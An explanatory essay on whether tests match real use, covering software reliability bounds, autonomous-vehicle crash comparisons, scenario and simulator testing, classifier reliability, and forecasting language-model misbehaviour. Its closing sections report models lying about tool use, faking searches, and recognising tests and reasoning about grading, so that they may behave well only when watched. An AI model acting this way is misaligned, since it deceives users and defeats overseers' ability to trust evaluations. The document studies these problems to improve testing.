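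If the profile keeps changing, old requests can distort the estimate. The paper's remedy is to run several versions of the model with different lengths of history and choose the one that best predicts the latest mix of requests. After larger changes in the profile, of up to 70 percentage points before rescaling, the average error was 0.019 with the chosen version, 0.054 with the full history, and 0.084 with the tests alone. For one service, the best version still estimated a failure rate of 0.094 when the true rate was 0.029.

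When the usage log is small, the prior strongly influences the estimated shares. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) replaces the single prior with a set of priors and reports a range. The assessor chooses only the total weight s that the priors carry. If a class appears m times in a log of M demands, its expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). If s is 2, a class that never appears in 20 logged demands could have an expected share as high as 9%. Testers could use the upper end of the range to decide how many extra tests the class needs.

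### Can a small change in the profile void the evidence?

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, rejects the idea that slightly lowering confidence is enough to account for a slightly wrong profile. Software has sharp decision points, where a tiny change in input can produce completely different behaviour. The chapter therefore argues that "a little bit" of change in the profile may change the system's behaviour a lot.

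A small shift in real use can't cause a large rise in the probability of failure on demand (pfd), even though a program's behaviour can change abruptly from one demand to another. If the program always responds to a given demand in the same way, its pfd is the total probability of the demands that make it fail. The pfd can therefore rise by no more than the fraction of use that moves to other demands. If at most 1% moves, the pfd can rise by at most 0.01.

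In practice, though, that damage may be far too large. A pfd of 0.001 could become 0.011 after a 1% change in use. For the maintenance mode that Ladkin and Littlewood described, a special input that arrives once in 500 demands would triple a pfd of 0.001. A change in the profile counts as small only if it is much smaller than the pfd the supplier wants to claim, and engineers can rarely measure a profile that accurately.

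The class-based bound is tighter because it uses the tests in the classes whose share of use has grown. In the five-class example, 10% of use moves to class 3, where the system has passed six tests. If the destination were unknown, the bound would have to rise from 0.001 to 0.101. Because it is known, the bound rises only to 0.040, and 300 more passed tests in class 3 would bring it back to 0.001.

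This reply to the objection works only if the tests within each class represent the demands that fall in that class in real use. Pietrantuono and colleagues make the same assumption when they let the shares of the classes change but keep the mix inside each class fixed.

Suppose the pharmacy program has a class for blood-thinner prescriptions, and all its tests in that class involve adults. A hospital then sends the program the same proportion of blood-thinner prescriptions as the tests did, but half of them are for children. The scale factor S is still 1, so the formula shows no loss of evidence. But the program may calculate children's doses with code that the tests never ran. The objection is entirely justified here because the formula doesn't account for changes within a class.

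Splitting the class into adults and children would reveal the problem. The testers could split it further by age, kidney function and other drugs, but each new class needs its own tests, and the testers can only separate cases they have thought of. If every possible prescription were its own class, most classes would have no tests.

The program's structure can suggest better divisions. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, rescaled a bound according to how often each segment of code runs, and in some cases obtained a maximum failure rate that holds for any change of profile. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula also works with code segments in place of classes, and would then show that the children's code had not been tested. The formula still assumes that a segment is as likely to fail each time it runs in use as in testing, which may be false if the segment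 fails only for unusual values.

A program proved correct for every input in a region will not fail there under any operational profile. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses mathematical reasoning to cover part of the input space and samples the rest. Calculating the overall failure probability still requires knowing what share of real use falls in the unproved part, and the paper's analysis assumes that the operational distribution is known exactly.

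The architecture in the Littlewood and Rushby chapter applies this idea to a whole system. It has a complex main channel and a backup that only has to bring the system to a safe state if the main channel fails. The backup is simple enough that engineers can plausibly argue it is perfect. Apart from causes that disable both channels, the chance of a dangerous failure is at most the main channel's pfd multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect.

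The chapter's example uses 0.001 for each of these and adds 0.00001 for common causes, which gives about 0.000011. The 0.00001 comes from a British nuclear limit per operating hour, which the chapter uses as if it were per demand. If a change of profile raised the main channel's pfd from 0.001 to 0.040, as in the five-class example, the total would rise to 0.00005. The system would be less than five times worse, instead of forty, because the argument that the backup is perfect doesn't depend on the profile.

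## Do test miles and simulated scenarios represent real driving?

For cars, engineers usually count crashes or deaths per mile, using the formula for continuous running with miles in place of hours. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, examines how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives RAND's answer as 275 million miles without a death, at 95% confidence. This is ln(20), or 2.996, divided by the human rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile.

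Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to cover the required distance. The leading developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate has a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A single fatal crash raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

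Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is almost RAND's distance, but Waymo's figures imply three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and they don't separate deaths from injuries. RAND's death rate is also a national average, while Waymo's miles come from five urban areas. A separate problem is that Waymo's total combines miles from many software versions.

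### Adding prior knowledge

In 2019 Zhao, Robu and colleagues reworked the RAND calculation with *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a full prior, which is hard to justify, but the conservative method needs only a partial belief, such as a probability θ that the rate is no higher than some very low value ε. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the weakest conclusion.

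If no deaths occur, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles, the probability that the true rate is at most p is therefore at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Suppose p is the human death rate and ε is a tenth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car's death rate is at most ε needs about 76 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the rate is at most p. One who starts out 50% sure needs 300 million miles, and one who starts out 10% sure needs 524 million. Prior knowledge can therefore shorten the test considerably, but only if the assessor has strong evidence from sources other than road testing.

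Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) say in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that finding suitable priors for automated vehicles remains an open problem. They add that both calculations assume a constant failure rate and independent miles, assumptions that software updates and changing roads can violate.

### Exposure

Researchers use *exposure* to mean the amount and kind of driving a vehicle does. A mile on an empty freeway and a mile through a busy junction at night count the same in a total, but their risks differ. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a car is designed to drive in, such as certain cities, roads and weather. Zhao and colleagues compare it to an operational profile without the probabilities, because it doesn't give the share of driving in each condition.

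Suppose human drivers crash 5 times per million miles on city streets and once per million miles on freeways. If they drive 40% of their miles on streets, they crash 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 times per million miles overall. A robotaxi fleet that drives 90% of its miles on streets should be compared with the rate humans would have on that mix of roads, which is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. If the fleet crashes 3 times per million miles, its crash rate is 35% lower than the human rate for the same mix of roads, even though it is 15% higher than the overall human rate of 2.6.

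The error can also make the fleet look safer than it is. If the fleet did only 10% of its driving on streets, the right benchmark would be 1.4 crashes per million miles. With 2 crashes per million miles, it would look safer than human drivers even though its crash rate was 43% higher than theirs. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a comparison of crashes per mile is valid only if the benchmark matches the fleet's geography and operating conditions.

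Matching weather and time of day is harder because few sources break down mileage that way. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The study had no mileage figures for day and night, so this difference doesn't show that Waymo is worse at night. Its taxis may do a larger share of their driving then.

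### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's researchers have published several peer-reviewed comparisons. Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into eleven types. According to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

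On its website, Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles. The table gives the number of crashes that Waymo's published percentages imply. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
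| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its human benchmarks come from police crash records and estimates of passenger-vehicle mileage, excluding freeways. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so Waymo reweights each city's benchmark towards the areas where its taxis drive most.

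The benchmark for injury crashes includes a second adjustment, for crashes that are not reported to police. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that these make up about 32% of injury crashes. If so, the true number is 1/0.68, or 1.47, times the recorded number. Without this correction, the human rate for any reported injury would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

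Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary from place to place and that a confidence interval for the estimate is hard to calculate. It does not correct for under-reporting of airbag or serious-injury crashes. Human drivers probably leave more of these crashes unreported than Waymo does, so the lack of correction should favour human drivers in the comparison.

The adjustment for location matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the streets its taxis use.

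Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while the rates in the IIHS study imply 76% fewer. Without the correction, both sources give about 1.3 for Phoenix and 1.7 for Los Angeles. They cover different years, but this agreement suggests that most of the difference in San Francisco comes from geography.

### What counts as a crash

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until June 2025, the rule covered almost any physical contact. Human drivers' crashes are usually recorded only if someone tells the police, so a raw count of the companies' reports makes robotaxis look much worse than they are.

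Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads, manual driving and events that weren't crashes, they had 736 incidents. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.

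Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% below the human rate of 4.06 in the same urban areas (rate ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). The study is a preprint submitted to a journal.

The definition of a crash affects this result far more than chance does. The next table applies different definitions to the driverless Waymo incidents in the study and compares each resulting rate with the same human rate.

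| Incidents counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with police-reported human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All usable incidents | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Police were involved (estimate) | about 83 | 1.7 | 59% lower |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The estimate in the second row uses a check from the study. Company reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. Teoh and colleagues infer that their method is conservative, since the police weren't involved in all the crashes they counted. But there were so many "no" cases that the 16% with police involvement outnumber the counted crashes without it. If the same percentages hold for driverless Waymos, the police were involved in about 83 incidents, more than the 64 in the study. Police involvement doesn't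 always lead to a crash report, so 83 may be too high, but even 83 would leave Waymo's rate well below the human rate.

Jang found that crash descriptions often leave out relevant facts. He used a language model to classify each crash by whether police would normally record it. The model output "no" for 240 of the 512 crashes in which the company had named a police agency in its report, outside the description. In 237 of those 240, the description didn't mention the police.

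Jang shows that counting tow-away crashes also misleads, though it seems more objective. Companies often tow a robotaxi with only slight damage because it can't resume driving itself. When Jang counted every tow, backing crashes' share of serious crashes appeared 10.3 times as large for robotaxis as for human drivers. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained.

Injury comparisons have a different problem, because a robotaxi can crash with nobody inside. In 31 of Teoh and colleagues' 64 Waymo crashes, the Waymo was empty. Six of those 31 crashes caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had led to these outcomes as often as the occupied cars' did, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and the reduction relative to human drivers would be 66% instead of 75%.

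Empty cars put fewer people at risk, which is a benefit but isn't evidence of better driving. Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of serious crashes that injure someone.

### Criticism and replies

Reweighting Teoh and colleagues' human crash rates to match Waymo's mix of cities barely changes their main result. Waymo did 56% of its driving in Phoenix and 10% in Los Angeles, while human drivers did 43% and 41%. Reweighting lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, and the reduction in crashes goes from 68% to 67%. But reweighting by city doesn't correct for differences within each city.

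The reduction also varies between cities, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco. In the human data, injury crashes make up 53% of recorded crashes in the San Francisco area, compared with 43% in Los Angeles, so San Francisco area police may record fewer minor crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are.

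In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) argues that because human crash rates vary greatly with conditions, companies making mileage claims can choose among benchmarks and have a reason to pick a flattering one. For example, they might count only crashes that were mostly their fault, or only insurance claims that were paid. He adds that every software update and every change in the environment may make earlier miles less relevant.

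Waymo's comparison avoids the first of those choices by counting crashes regardless of fault. The company publishes the report numbers of its crashes so that others can check them, and it says its methods follow a published checklist for such studies. These are good answers to the charge of cherry-picking, but they don't address whether miles driven before an update still count after it.

Koopman also objects that an average can hide particular dangers, such as negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group of people to another. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists, which partly addresses this objection. In the much smaller IIHS study, Waymos had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Three crashes are too few to show whether Waymos hit cyclists more or less often than human drivers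 do.

Fatal crashes are rarer still. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 0.022 per million miles, and at that rate they would have been in about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet only as safe as the human drivers would have had a 33% chance of the same result. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that Waymo's taxis drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

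Some objections concern what safety should mean. Teoh and colleagues note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Streetsblog adds that crash counts leave out incidents in which robotaxis block emergency vehicles or pass stopped school buses. Waymo welcomed the IIHS study as confirmation of its own analyses, but a lower crash rate doesn't resolve either objection.

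### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Driving test miles is slow and expensive, so most developers prefer *scenario-based testing*. A *scenario* is a short sequence of events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Engineers first write a *logical scenario*, which gives ranges of values, such as a car speed of 20 to 40 mph and a gap of 5 to 30 metres. For each test, they then choose exact values from those ranges to make a *concrete scenario*, which they run in a simulator, on a test track or on the road.

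Zhao and colleagues define the *probability of failure per scenario*, or pfs, as the chance that the car fails in a concrete scenario drawn at random from real driving. The pfs is the pfd with each scenario treated as a demand. The assessor decides what counts as a failure, such as a crash or a near miss. Logical scenarios are the classes of demand, so the pfs is the sum of their failure probabilities, each weighted by its share of real driving.

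Developers often report *coverage*, the proportion of logical scenarios they have tested. Full coverage isn't enough to calculate the pfs, because it provides neither the scenarios' shares nor their failure probabilities. Even the failure rate within one logical scenario may be misleading if the testers chose unusually hard values. Reweighting the results can correct for this, and accelerated testing depends on that correction.

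Many developers use scenarios mainly to find and fix faults. Zhao and colleagues compared this with *mile-based testing*, which takes scenarios as they come up in ordinary driving. In their simple model, the car has one fault, any failure reveals it, and repair removes it without adding new ones. If the fault gives the car a pfs of q, the expected pfs after t random scenarios is q(1 − q)^t, because the fault remains only if every test missed it.

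In scenario-based testing, suppose each test of logical scenario i has a chance dᵢ of revealing the fault, and the testers run tᵢ such tests. The expected pfs afterwards is

q(1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ.

For example, suppose the fault causes a failure in one real scenario in 10,000, and the testers run 10,000 tests. Mile-based testing misses the fault 37% of the time. Now suppose the scenario-based testers divide their tests equally among 100 logical scenarios, only one of which can trigger the fault. Within that scenario, they choose each value as often as it occurs in real driving.

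| Affected logical scenario's share of real driving | Chance that one test of it reveals the fault | Chance that scenario-based testing misses the fault | Chance that mile-based testing misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 1% | 1% | 37% | 37% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

Scenario-based testing is far better than ordinary test driving at finding a fault that affects a rare situation, because it tests that situation much more often. It is less effective when the fault affects a common situation, because most of the tests cover other situations. The two methods are equally effective when the affected situation makes up 1/n of real driving, where n is the number of logical scenarios. If a fault can appear equally in every situation, scenario-based testing is better only when the testers choose values that trigger the fault more often than real driving does.

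The model is very simple, since real cars have many faults and repairs can introduce new ones. But it still shows that neither method is always better at finding faults, which is a reason for developers to use both.

### Does a simulator match the road?

A simulator can also generate ordinary traffic and count crashes per simulated mile. *TeraSim* (2025) describes such a test of the planning module in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. In about 6,000 runs, the module crashed once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The module received the exact location of everything around it from the simulator, so the test excluded perception errors. Whether the software would crash this often on real roads depends on how closely the simulated traffic matches real traffic.

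Zhao and colleagues propose a measure of this match called *risk estimation fidelity*. Testers estimate the pfs once from real scenarios and once from simulated ones. The simulator meets the standard if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance ε with probability greater than 1 − α. The difference comes from chance variation in the real sample, chance variation in the simulated sample, and the simulator's bias. Running more tests reduces the chance variation, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

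In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 0.034, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 0.0225. They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 0.02. The estimated difference is 0.0115, with a standard error of about 0.0088, so the probability that the true difference is within 0.02 is only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises this to 91%. The developers then improve the simulator and see 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, which just meets the 95% requirement.

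Next the developers run 50,000 scenarios in the approved simulator and get a near-miss rate of 0.0283, with a 95% interval from about 0.027 to 0.030. That interval applies only to the simulator. The standard allowed the simulator and road estimates to differ by 0.02, so the road rate could be anywhere from about 0.008 to 0.048. The original 500 road scenarios already gave a narrower interval, from about 0.018 to 0.050. The extra simulated runs add little information about the road rate unless the developers have other reasons to trust the simulator.

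The method works worst for rare failures, which matter most. If the car fails in one road scenario in 1,000, it has a 61% chance of completing 500 road tests without a failure. A simulator in which the car never fails would then agree perfectly with the road results. The formula from the example would give an estimated error of zero, and the simulator would pass at any confidence level.

Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem and say that proving a simulator faithful would also require evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development. They say developers should also recheck the simulator against road data after the car enters service. They note that similar failure rates can come from entirely different failures. A simulator that predicts some crashes that would not happen and misses an equal number of real ones could still meet the standard. Because missed crashes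 are much more dangerous, Zhao and colleagues suggest changing the measure to treat the two errors differently.

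## Can tests represent the real use of an AI model?

An image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, is about the easiest kind of AI model to test statistically, because each picture is a separate demand with one right answer. In 2021 Zhao and several co-authors proposed a reliability model for classifiers. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended that model to larger images and robots.

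The method estimates the *probability of misclassification per random input* (pmi), which is the probability of failure on demand (pfd) when each picture counts as a demand. Classifiers are known to change their answer when someone slightly alters the pixels, so a pass on one picture is weak evidence about others that look almost the same. The method therefore also tests slightly altered versions of each picture.

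### From cells to a failure probability

The simplest demonstration uses points in a square instead of pictures. Each point has two coordinates between 0 and 1, and the classifier has to label it, say as a red or a green traffic light. There are four steps:

1. Divide the square into cells so small that every point in a cell should have the same correct label. The closest two data points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the team made the cells 0.004 wide. That gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.
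2. Estimate each cell's share of real use. The team treated the collected data as a random sample of real use and spread each data point into a smooth hump of probability, a technique called *kernel density estimation*. The combined height of the humps at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives its share.
3. Estimate the chance of misclassification in each cell by giving the classifier random points from it. Data points in the cell supply the correct label. If there are none, the method uses whichever label the classifier itself gives most often in that cell. If the data points disagree, the method assumes that the classifier is always wrong there.
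4. Multiply each cell's share by its chance of misclassification, and add up the results. This is the weighted sum for classes of demand, with 62,500 classes.

The estimated pmi was 0.0049. A plain average over the cells, which ignores how often each one occurs in use, was only 0.0030. The weighted figure is higher because most errors occur near the middle of the square, where the data are densest. (The paper gives 0.000004 as the variance of the estimate, which by its own formula would put the 97.5% upper bound at 0.0088. The printed bound of 0.0049 is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.)

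The classifier's error rate on ordinary test data was 0.018, nearly four times the estimated pmi. If the test data are a random sample of real use, that error rate is a direct estimate of the pmi, so the gap needs explaining. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the classifier is robust to small changes. It may also arise because, in cells without data, the method treats the classifier's own prediction as correct. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that treating the prediction as correct is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions.

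### Why real images are harder

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into ten parts would produce 10^3,072 cells, nearly all of them empty. Dong and colleagues instead used a second neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and estimated the operational profile in that smaller space. They then tested only the regions around a sample of images.

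They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They also compared normal training with *adversarial training*, in which the classifier learns from images altered to fool it.

| Classifier | Error on ordinary test images | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
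| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The third row best supports the method. A classifier that gets 91.5% of test photographs right does poorly on slightly altered versions of them. Adversarial training makes it worse on ordinary photographs but much better on altered ones.

The other three estimates are below the ordinary test error, the first by a factor of 50. That is hard to believe, because the method adds harder tests. A likely cause is that 60,000 of MNIST's 70,000 images were used to train the classifier, so most of the tested regions surround training images. I would trust these figures more for comparing two classifiers than as failure probabilities.

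Dong and colleagues also ran the method on a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut the robot's average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warned that such a large loss could make the robot less reliable overall.

Dong and colleagues list unsolved problems at nearly every step. Testers have to learn the profile from sparse data, find the correct label for new images, and work out how inputs vary within a region. They also have to detect very rare errors and choose a fair sample from an enormous number of regions. Dong and colleagues add that developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of image, so the data may not match real use. They expect self-driving cars to be easier, because developers have millions of miles of road data.

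### What people ask language models to do

Dividing inputs into cells assumes that similar inputs need the same response. This assumption doesn't hold for text, because adding the word "not" to a question can reverse its correct answer. Each input also includes the earlier turns of the conversation.

Testers can still measure broad categories of use. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies three-quarters of consumer conversations as practical guidance, information seeking or writing, and describes coding as a niche activity. On Anthropic's Claude, coding was the top use in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

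Part of this difference comes from what each company counts. OpenAI excludes enterprise customers and its coding product, Codex, so it says its data probably underrepresent business and technical use. Anthropic's sample includes traffic from its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) separates that traffic from conversations, which should help testers build a profile for each.

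Common benchmarks cover a small part of either profile. SWE-Bench tests whether a model can fix reported problems in software projects, and AIME is a mathematics competition for school students. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* gives requests for a workout plan or help choosing health insurance as typical of ChatGPT, and neither benchmark includes these. A supplier whose model scores highly on both has evidence about programming and mathematics but needs separate evidence for other uses.

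The number of different tasks is a further difficulty. Anthropic (2026) found over 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai, its chat service, and the ten most common made up only 24% of sampled conversations. The rest average about 0.025% each, so a random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain, on average, less than one example of each. That sample can still support a bound of 0.001 on the overall failure rate while the mix of tasks stays the same. If any task might come to dominate, each needs its own 3,000 tests, or about nine million in all.

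The mix of tasks people use AI models for changes over time. Within about a year, information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the top ten tasks' share of Claude.ai traffic fell from 24% to 19% in three months. It also found that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. The same model may therefore be more reliable for experienced users than for beginners, and tests written by experts could overstate how well it serves beginners.

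### Tests built from real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in service can avoid writing a profile by hand and sample its traffic instead. OpenAI researchers described such "production evaluations" in December 2025. In June 2026 they published a larger study of the idea, under the name *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure:

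1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use another AI model as the grader to count each known kind, and treat its rate as a forecast.
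5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It revised the forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched.

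| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The second row is impressive because the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The last row is the worst failure of the 20. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sixfold, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

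Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the existing tests predicted seven. Three of the six changes the existing tests missed were in extremist content, where no model failed on any test prompt, so the tests could not show a change.

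Hard prompts can also understate how often a model fails in real use. GPT-5.4 had no recorded failures on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, yet it produced such content 11.4 times per 100,000 replies in real use.

A simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, was on average at least as accurate as the simulation. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Developers don't know before release which rates will change that much, so they can't use the simulation only for those.

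To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own recent conversations, which removed any difference in the operational profile. The largest errors remained even with these representative inputs, mainly because of differences between the test harness and the live service. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team says it has since fixed the main suspected cause.

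### What past traffic leaves out

Privacy rules make the sample less representative. The study covered only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People with sensitive requests may be more likely to opt out, so the sample may contain too few such requests.

Outside researchers can't see even this filtered traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average. For six categories connected with *agentic* work, in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. (The two averages must be of different kinds, because errors that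 large in six of 19 categories would push a plain average above 12.) About two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, so they contain little agentic work.

Tool use is hard to test even with private data, because a model may edit files or send network requests, and letting an unreleased model do so on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and had a third model try to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitator could consult the original session, the code, and records of past tool responses. That is good evidence of realism, although a simulated session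 can look real and still omit the rare tool failure that leads a model to misbehave.

New capabilities have no past traffic. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Conversations from March could not have shown what people would ask the new generator to do.

Simulations are also likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but this works only if the old conversations include the kind of request that triggers the failure.

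### Models that can recognise a test

Tests can match real use in topic and difficulty but still differ in ways that let a model recognise that it is being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will have a lower failure rate in testing than in use.

Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model's work.

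| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 29% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

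The class-based bound shows how much this could matter. Suppose we divide demands into conversations that look like tests and conversations that look real. Those that look real make up about 95% of real use, but only about one of the 10,000 scheming tests looks real. Even if the model passed all 10,000, that one test would be almost no evidence of how it behaves in that 95% of use.

That is the worst case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. For example, the copy nearly always identified AIME as a test, but GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about the grading while solving the problems. The danger is greater in tests of honesty or obedience, which a model can pass by behaving well only when it detects signs of monitoring.

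There is some evidence that models' awareness of being tested already affects test results. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this evaluation awareness had influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI trained its o3 model to follow rules against scheming, and covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company warned that better recognition of tests may have contributed to the fall. Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which worked on the experiment, says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of the training at least doubled evaluation awareness. In another training run, it rose from 2% early in training to 20.6% late in training.

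Simulated deployment largely avoids the obvious cues, as the first two rows of the table show. But in that comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference.

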